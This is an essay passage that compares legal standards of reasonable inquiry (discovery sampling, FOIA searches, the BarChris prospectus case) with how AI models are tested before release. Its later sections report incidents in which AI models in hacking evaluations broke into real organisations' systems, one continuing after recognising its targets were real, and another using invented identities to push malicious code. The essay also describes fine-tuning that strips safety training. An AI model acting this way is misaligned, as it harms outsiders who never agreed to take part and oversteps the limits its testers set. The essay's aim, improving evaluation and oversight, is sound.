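The distinction between taste and technical fitness also reflects what a court can find out. The reasonableness standard applies to qualities that "other knowledgeable persons can judge". Someone in the aluminium trade can say whether a wall is uniform enough for a factory, but no expert can establish that a man ought to like his portrait. If outsiders can judge the work, a court has less need to ask whether the buyer's dissatisfaction was sincere, which is often hard to prove.

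Posner admitted that his account of what the companies wanted was "conjecture". He discounted the words "artistic effect" because they were number 17 in a list of conditions in a general-purpose form. He also accepted that some courts would have asked only whether General Motors was honest, and that General Motors could have reserved the right to follow its own taste by saying so clearly in the contract. The court therefore left companies free to choose good faith as the standard, but concluded that these companies probably hadn't.

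### Searching for documents in a lawsuit

General Motors and Mattei would have to live with the work they were judging. Before an American trial, each side must give the other relevant documents, even damaging ones, in a process called discovery. The side searching for documents usually gains by stopping early, because a shorter search costs less and may miss an embarrassing email that it would otherwise have to hand over.

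In federal courts, part (g) of *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* requires a lawyer to sign a disclosure, certifying that it is complete and correct to the best of her knowledge and "belief formed after a reasonable inquiry". A lawyer who believes her client has handed over everything, but never asked where the client keeps its emails, has not met this standard. The rule doesn't specify how much inquiry is reasonable, which is hard to judge when a company has millions of files.

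A discovery order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* gives a much more exact procedure. Buyers of chicken had accused producers of conspiring to raise prices, and the case was so large that the district judge later ruled on 38 separate motions for judgment without a trial (Durkin, 2023). The order, by Magistrate Judge Gilbert (2018), set out how each side had to check its own search for documents.

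Under the order, a side begins the check once it "reasonably believes" that it has found substantially all the relevant documents it must hand over. It draws a random sample of 3,000 documents, some from those it marked as relevant and some from those it discarded. A lawyer who knows the case then reviews the sample without knowing how each document was classified before, which prevents her from simply confirming the earlier decisions. The opponent receives the results and any relevant documents in the sample that the search had missed, except those protected by legal privilege.

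#### Estimating what the search missed

The main result is an estimate of recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. The arithmetic is easiest to follow if the whole sample comes from the discarded documents. Suppose a search finds 20,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000 others. The reviewer checks 3,000 random discards and finds that 6 are relevant, or 0.2%. At that rate, the whole discard pile contains about 1,800 relevant documents, so

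recall ≈ 20,000 / (20,000 + 1,800) ≈ 92%.

Since 6 is a small number, chance could easily have made it 4 or 9. A 95% interval for the number of missed documents runs from about 660 to 3,900, which puts recall between roughly 84% and 97%. Even if the reviewer had found no relevant discards, by the rule of three there could still be up to 900 missed documents, and recall could be as low as about 96%.

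The actual order divides the sample among three piles if software helped with the search. The pile sizes and results in this table are invented, but the sample sizes and the method come from the order.

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as relevant | 20,000 | 500 | 480 | 19,200 |
| Rejected by a human reviewer | 100,000 | 500 | 5 | 1,000 |
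| Excluded by software, with no human review | 800,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 800 |

Recall is then 19,200 out of 21,000, or about 91%. Sampling the first pile stops a side from improving its score by marking thousands of irrelevant documents as relevant. The estimate is uncertain because each relevant document in the last sample represents 400 in the pile. If the reviewer had found three instead of two, recall would have fallen to just under 90%.

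#### Why the order has no pass mark

Under Gilbert's order, a recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate search, but recall alone doesn't determine whether the search was adequate. The two sides must also consider whether the missed documents contain anything new and important. If the discarded documents still include a substantial number of relevant ones that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the searching side continues the search and repeats the check as needed. If the sides can't agree, a special master (an expert who handles such disputes for the court) decides, and the sides can ask the court to review the decision.

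It makes sense not to rely on the percentage alone, because one memo recording an agreement on prices could matter more than 1,800 copies of an industry newsletter. But if there were five such memos among 900,000 discarded documents, a random sample of 3,000 would have less than a 2% chance of including even one. The opponent can therefore use the check to judge the general quality of the search, but learns very little from it about rare documents.

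The sample also can't detect relevant documents that were missing from the collection. The order assumes that the collection is adequate, but a side may have used keywords to build it. Suppose that, in the simpler example, the keywords left out 4,000 relevant documents. The true recall would be about 78%, but the sample would still give an estimate of 92%. The order addresses this separately by letting the opponent propose changes to the keywords before the search and more keywords later.

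A third weakness is that the reviewer works for the side whose search she is checking, and may have taken part in it. The opponent gets copies of the missed documents she calls relevant, but not those she calls irrelevant. If she is too strict about what counts as relevant, recall will look better than it is, and the opponent may not be able to tell. Even so, the procedure is far better than a signature alone, because it gives the opponent evidence about the discards, which they can use to argue that the search isn't finished.

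### Why courts trust government agencies more

Courts rely much more on the searcher's own account in disputes over government records requested under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). According to the D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court in Washington, the agency must show "beyond material doubt" that its search was reasonably calculated to find all relevant documents. FOIA Wiki's *Sufficiency of an Agency's Search* quotes the usual explanation that a court considers whether the search was adequate, not whether other documents might exist.

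An agency can usually meet this standard with a reasonably detailed sworn statement from an official. In *Prison Legal News v. Lappin* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that courts presume such statements are made in good faith, and that a requester can't overcome the presumption by speculating about undiscovered documents. The requester needs evidence that raises "substantial doubt", such as signs that the agency overlooked something. The agency doesn't have to give anyone a random sample of the documents it discarded.

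This presumption only makes a court more willing to believe the official's description of what the agency did. The agency must still have searched reasonably, not just in good faith, so it would lose if its official honestly described a careless search.

Ryan Shapiro's dispute with the FBI shows what kind of evidence can overcome the presumption. He wanted records about "mosaic theory", the idea that people can combine harmless-looking pieces of released information to expose secrets. The FBI told him it had no records matching one of his requests. Shapiro then asked for records of how the FBI had handled his requests, and received a spreadsheet that listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive to the earlier request.

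In *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, the FBI said in a sworn statement that files it had first called responsive had turned out, on review, either to be irrelevant or to have been legally destroyed. Judge Williams (2019) found this inadequate. The FBI hadn't explained why it changed its mind about the files. It had blacked out the numbers of some files and never said which explanation applied to them. It also gave no facts to show that the missing files had been destroyed. At the hearing, the government's lawyer suggested that the FBI had recorded the destruction in a log, and Williams wrote that a sworn statement explaining this would be enough.

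He avoided demanding too much because, he reasoned, agencies would mark fewer files as promising if every promising first result led to a long legal fight. That concern is fair, because a rule that punishes people for honestly recording their doubts will probably produce worse records.

But Shapiro was lucky to have the spreadsheet. Williams noted that the FBI might have been entitled to withhold it as an internal working document. Without it, Shapiro would have had much less evidence against the official's account of those files. Being allowed to rebut a presumption gives outsiders little protection if they need inside information to do so and can't get it.

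### The bowling alley company

BarChris Construction built bowling alleys during an American bowling boom. Its customers paid a small part of the price up front and most of the rest over several years, so the company constantly needed cash. In May 1961, it raised money by selling convertible debentures, which are bonds that investors can exchange for shares. By 1962, the industry had built too many alleys, and in October BarChris filed for bankruptcy protection. Investors sued the people responsible for the debentures' prospectus.

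Judge McLean found serious errors in BarChris's prospectus in *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968). The prospectus reported $6.9 million in unfilled orders when the correct figure was $2.4 million. It didn't disclose that customers had fallen badly behind on their payments, that the company owed its officers money, or that the company would use about $1 million of investors' money to pay old debts.

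Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors could recover losses from the company, its directors, everyone else who signed the registration statement containing the prospectus, the auditors, and the underwriters (the investment banks that sold the debentures). Everyone except the company could escape liability by proving that, after a reasonable investigation, they reasonably believed the statements were true. The standard of reasonableness is that of a prudent person managing their own property. California's exception for false statements about AI risk also requires good faith and reasonableness, but section 11 explicitly requires an investigation.

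Defendants had a lighter duty for figures that an outside expert had certified. The auditing firm Peat, Marwick had certified the 1960 accounts, so the other defendants did not have to investigate them. They only had to believe the accounts and have no reasonable ground for doubt.

#### The lawyer who believed the prospectus

Grant was both a director and the lawyer who drafted the prospectus. After watching him testify at length, McLean concluded that Grant was honest and had believed what the prospectus said. Company officers had also misled Grant. His defence still failed, except on the audited figures.

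Grant had asked questions, accepted the answers and hardly looked at the documents. He never asked to see the contracts behind the $6.9 million in orders. He also didn't read BarChris's agreements with its finance company, which would have shown that BarChris was liable for 100% of the value of certain deals instead of 25%. When the treasurer told him that some executive committee meetings had been too routine to write up, Grant didn't ask for the notes, which recorded a long discussion of customers' unpaid debts.

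Grant even missed an error about his own firm. The prospectus said that the firm had received $13,000 in fees, but $8,711 of that had not been paid. He could have found this out by asking his bookkeeper, and the answer might have led him to discover how short of cash BarChris was.

Grant argued that the court was really asking lawyers to audit their clients. McLean agreed that requiring an audit would be unreasonable, but said that requiring "a check of matters easily verifiable" was not. He pointed out that honest clients also make mistakes, and that the way to catch those mistakes is to compare what clients say with the written record.

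#### How the duty changed with the role

McLean considered each person separately. The table gives the main findings.

| Defendant | What they did | What the court expected | Did the defence succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russo, who ran the company, and Kircher, its treasurer | They knew the true facts | People who know that a statement is false can't blame the lawyers for missing it | No |
| Trilling, the controller | He supplied figures when asked and left the rest to others | Anyone who signs must investigate, however junior | No |
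| Birnbaum, a young company lawyer and new director | He relied on his colleagues | A lawyer should know that the law requires him to check | Only for the audited figures |
| Auslander and Rose, outside directors for one month | They made general inquiries and accepted the officers' assurances | Even a new director must learn the relevant facts | Only for the audited figures |
| Grant, the lawyer and director | He asked questions without checking the answers | He had to do more than other directors because he wrote the document | Only for the audited figures |
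| Drexel, the lead underwriter | Its staff asked good questions, and its lawyers barely checked the answers | Underwriters must try to verify what the company tells them | Only for the audited figures |
| Peat, Marwick, the auditors | An inexperienced accountant did most of the work | Auditors must meet the standards of their profession | No |

People with more expertise or responsibility were held to a higher standard, but those with less still had to meet one. Rose spent about ten minutes reading an early version of the document. Auslander signed one page without realising that it belonged to a registration statement. Both believed what the officers told them, and McLean accepted that they had had little time to learn about the company. But he thought excusing them for being new would defeat the purpose of a law meant to protect investors.

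The underwriters had a stronger argument, citing a New York decision that directors may rely on what a company's officers tell them, since business would be impossible if nobody could trust the people appointed to handle details. McLean replied that the underwriters had not appointed these officers. The company wanted the banks to sell its debentures, so its officers had a reason to exaggerate. If underwriters could simply repeat what the company told them, investors would gain nothing from holding underwriters liable.

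This is persuasive, but it leaves open how much checking would have been enough. Drexel's lawyers had sent a junior colleague to the company for one day to read the minutes and major contracts, and the only "major contract" he could later remember seeing was an insurance policy. Nobody had made a serious attempt to verify the uncertified parts, so the court never had to decide a close case. McLean had almost no earlier decisions to follow, and he said no rigid rule could suit every case.

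#### Two alleys that were nearly finished

Part of the case was about whether building work was complete. The auditors had let BarChris count part of each unfinished alley's price as 1960 sales, in proportion to the work done, which was a normal accounting method. But Berardi, the accountant who did most of the audit work, counted two alleys as 100% complete because he thought they were close enough. The company's own estimates were 78% and 82%, and an inspection in early January had put the first alley at 75%.

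McLean found no justification for rounding unfinished work up to complete. The mistake added $148,900 to reported sales of about $9.2 million. But he decided that the errors in the 1960 sales and earnings, taken together, would not have deterred an ordinary investor in such a fast-growing company, so the mistake did not by itself make the auditors liable.

### When courts expect someone to check

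McLean excused some of Berardi's other mistakes. BarChris had borrowed $145,000 for a few weeks to improve its year-end bank balance. Berardi missed this, but he could have discovered it only by reading through the company's correspondence, and he had no reason to suspect anything. McLean also excused him for recording the sale of Howard Lanes Annex, an alley BarChris had not sold, because there was no evidence of any record that would have warned him.

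But he recorded the sale of an alley called Heavenly Lanes without realising that it was the same place as Capitol Lanes, which BarChris was running itself. A card in the company's records had both names on it. He had also seen that a Capitol Lanes company was paying rent and held insurance, so he had good reason to look further. McLean called the question close but decided it against the auditors.

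The difference was mainly how easily Berardi could have found the truth and whether anything had prompted him to look. Judges applied similar reasoning to the FBI's destruction log and Grant's unread contracts. They are more willing to accept an honest opinion when there is no fact to check, as with a portrait. When a fact is easy to check, courts tend to expect people to check it, even if the person who failed to do so was honest.

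## Where the legal comparisons fail for AI models

AI developers could adopt, with little change, several habits that courts expect of inventors and company directors. One is to state the purpose before judging the tests. Harding lost because nobody had shown that his tests predicted how his plastic would perform on electrical wire, its intended use. A developer should likewise write down what a model is for. A set of biology questions might be enough to test a model that only summarises medical papers, but not one that plans experiments and orders materials.

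The test should resemble the planned use. The trial judge in Kocher's case didn't accept testing loose sheets of armour as a test of a whole vehicle. Testing a model without the tools that customers will connect to it is a similar mistake.

Records made at the time are just as useful for AI as for patents. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to see whether its models had reached the internet from sealed environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, starting in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed. Without the saved transcripts, probably nobody would have connected the break-ins with the tests.

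Patent courts would also want corroboration, since both the records and the account of them come from Anthropic. The company was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts.

| Legal standard | Counterpart in model testing | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction to practice: the invention works for its intended purpose | Evidence that the model is safe for a stated use | People may use the model for something else |
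| Experimental use: the inventor controls the test and records it | A limited trial under the developer's control | The trial can harm outsiders |
| Reasonable diligence: steady effort | A log of the testers' hours and attempts | A long search can still miss the danger |
| Corroboration of the inventor's word | Outside evaluators check the raw records | Evaluators often see too little |
| Random samples of discarded documents | A second reviewer rechecks a random sample of transcripts | Nobody can list all the uses of a model |
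| Reasonable investigation before selling securities | Whoever signs off compares the summary with the logs | The logs may not reveal the danger |

### How much failure the law tolerates

An inventor's tests must show that an invention works "beyond a probability of failure", which leaves room for occasional failures. Anthropic's review shows how lenient that would be as a safety standard. The break-ins happened in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A test environment that kept models away from other people's computers in more than 99.99% of runs would surely satisfy the court if someone tried to patent it, but the six failures harmed organisations that had never agreed to take part.

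Patent law can be lenient because usually only the ownership of a patent is at stake, and securities law is stricter because investors' money is at stake. A regulator could go further for AI and set the tolerated failure rate according to the possible harm.

However, a stricter standard may be impossible to meet through trials alone. For a failure that could kill thousands of people, the tolerable rate may be so low that no practical number of trials without a failure could demonstrate it. The developer would need other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks an ability an attack would require or that a safeguard would stop the attack.

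### Deciding before the harm, without an opponent

The emails that defeated Kocher's claim came to light because the government was contesting it and court rules required him to hand over documents. A developer decides on a release before anyone has been harmed, and the people with the best reason to object may not know they are at risk. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had no chance to challenge the test environment beforehand.

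Outside evaluators are the closest substitute for an opponent. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) finds that developers often give them limited access, information they can't verify, and days instead of weeks to work. Apollo and AISI, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many evaluators have only black-box access, so they can send prompts and read the replies but can't examine the model's internal activity.

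The paper proposes three levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. A large jump in ability would call for a partial view of the model's internals and substantial information about it. Full access, including the ability to retrain the model, might suit a model with radically new abilities or a deployment decision that depends on the evaluation. Taken literally, that last condition would cover every outside test a developer relies on to approve deployment.

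Developers may object that evaluators could leak trade secrets and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries manage these problems with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. Those measures seem adequate for most of the risk. But even an evaluator with full access has no judge who can order the developer to produce its documents, which is a litigant's main advantage.

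### One useful purpose and countless possible uses

An inventor whose patent claim names no use can succeed by proving any substantial one, and a single successful trial can prove that a pump, for example, works. Showing that an AI model is safe is much harder, because the developer must show that none of its uses is seriously dangerous, and failed attacks in testing, however many, don't prove that the model can't carry one out.

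Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testing can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. A model that finds a software flaw can do at least that much, but if it finds none, the testers may have used it badly. On one benchmark they cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of a certain type. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

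Statistics can help if future tasks resemble the test. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but attackers don't choose their tasks from it. Testers may also fail to imagine the relevant danger. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that human experts had missed.

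In the procedure for checking a document search, a computer can pick 3,000 of the discarded documents at random because they all exist, but nobody can draw a random sample from everything people will ever ask an AI model to do.

A developer can make testing more manageable by restricting the model's use. If a hospital uses a model only to summarise records, and the model has no other tools, testers can examine that use fairly thoroughly. But the restriction has to hold in practice, and the developer can't enforce one on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

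### Ability gained after the test

A model can become more capable after its tests even if nobody changes its weights, because users can give it more computing time or better software. This differs from Kocher's armour, which didn't get stronger after the Army tested it.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of computing time by giving the same models larger budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per hacking task increased the estimated time horizon from about two hours to 14 hours. This horizon is for an 80% success rate, whereas METR's is for 50%. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

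Extra computing time didn't help on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. The full technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), recommends reporting ability as a curve across budgets instead of a single score. It also warns that a flat curve may mean only that the test's rules prevented the model from using the extra budget.

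#### Better software around the model

A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and decides when it should try again. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let three open models revise their own harnesses while their weights stayed fixed. The models had records of their failures on one set of command-line tasks but not on a second set. On the second set, one model's success rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, and the other two gained about 14 percentage points each.

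These gains probably overstate what a user could add to a well-tested model. The researchers started with a deliberately minimal harness. They also rejected any change that lowered the score on the second set, so that set wasn't an entirely fresh test.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on general office and research tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold, or by 14 points when runs affected by a software fault were included. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points. The results didn't support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. One of the scaffolds also had different tools, which may explain part of the gap.

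Other comparisons found smaller effects. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant difference between those two commercial coding products and METR's own scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate on coding tasks by at most eight percentage points. A plausible reading of all four studies is that replacing a poor scaffold with a good one improves results much more than switching between good ones. Developers who test with the best available software therefore leave less capability for users to discover later.

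Changing the scaffold can also affect how safely a model behaves. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that models gave safe responses 75.9% of the time when researchers queried them directly, but 68.6% of the time under a "map-reduce" set-up, which splits a task into parts and combines the answers. Two other set-ups made almost no difference. These figures are averages across four benchmarks that define safety differently, so they are only a rough guide.

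Attackers don't need much money to improve a model's performance. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with an open model that solved 58% of a set of hacking exercises in a single attempt. They improved on this by more than 40% with less than $36 of computing time. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure. Some of the gain came from allowing more attempts, which a real target might prevent by locking an account. The exercises also came from a competition for high-school students, so the study is better evidence that models can be improved cheaply than that $36 is enough to build a serious cyberweapon.

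#### Further training

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites research in which a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars were enough to remove a model's safety training. The paper therefore argues that an evaluation of the original model doesn't carry over to modified versions. A company can detect misuse and cut off access when customers train a model through its service, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

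OpenAI tried to anticipate such changes before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imitated a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained the model until it almost never refused a harmful request, then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

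The altered model improved substantially on many biology tests. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. On outside tests by SecureBio, the two models performed about equally well. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This approach is much better than testing only the released version because it estimates what the model could become. It still depends on the developer being at least as skilled as later attackers, who may have methods that didn't exist in 2025.

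*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes a simpler rule for changes that developers make themselves, which is to retest the affected parts after any material change to a model's training, design, tools or release method. California's rules for driverless cars work similarly. Developers can't apply this rule to changes made by other people, so an open-weight model also needs a worst-case test before release.

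### When the test itself does harm

Unlike armour on a firing range, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. In Anthropic's July incidents, models instead mistook real computers for part of a test.

The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. According to the instructions, they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

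The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic finds this pattern mildly encouraging, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

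AISI discovered a similar problem in its own tests two days before Anthropic published its findings. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

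Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities. These choices follow the sensible principle that a test should resemble real use, but a more realistic hacking test can also do more damage. AISI now plans to monitor such tests as they run and to require a specific justification for internet access.

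Patent law gives little guidance on this trade-off, because its experimental-use exception doesn't depend on whether a test is safe.

A stopping rule for AI therefore needs a limit on the harm that testing may cause as well as a target for evidence. For example, testers could halt an exercise as soon as a model contacts a system that isn't on an agreed list. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. A test halted this way, like any abandoned test, shouldn't count towards sign-off.

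### Expert testimony and flexible standards

A lawyer might reply that courts have always had to judge unfamiliar inventions, and that they do so by hearing from experts and adjusting the amount of testing to the problem. An AI expert could explain to a jury why a model needs another test, much as Barry's expert explained the need for follow-up examinations.

This reply works well for changes made after testing. Experts can measure how much a new tool or a larger computing budget adds, and a flexible standard can require more testing for bigger changes. Wei and colleagues note that American tort law, which covers claims for compensation, may already require developers to consider foreseeable modifications to their models.

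Flexibility also helps with the tolerated rate of failure, because a court can demand stronger proof when a mistake could kill people. It helps less with open-ended use, because experts can recommend restrictions for the dangers they know about but can't testify about a danger nobody has thought of.

Expert testimony is even weaker on whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Surgeons can testify from experience about spines shifting after an operation because they have seen it happen many times. AI experts can report experiments on particular models, but they have no comparable experience of how a new model will behave once it believes nobody is testing it.

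The harm from testing shows how quickly expert judgement can become outdated. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also says its configuration choices were common practice among evaluators, so a court that defined reasonable care by common practice might have approved the set-up. Experts now know to recommend tighter controls, so the reply should be stronger for the next test of this kind.

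The reply doesn't solve the problem that the developer has no opponent. In a trial, each side can call its own experts and question the other side's. A developer that decides alone can consult several experts, follow the one who favours release, and keep what the others said inside the company.
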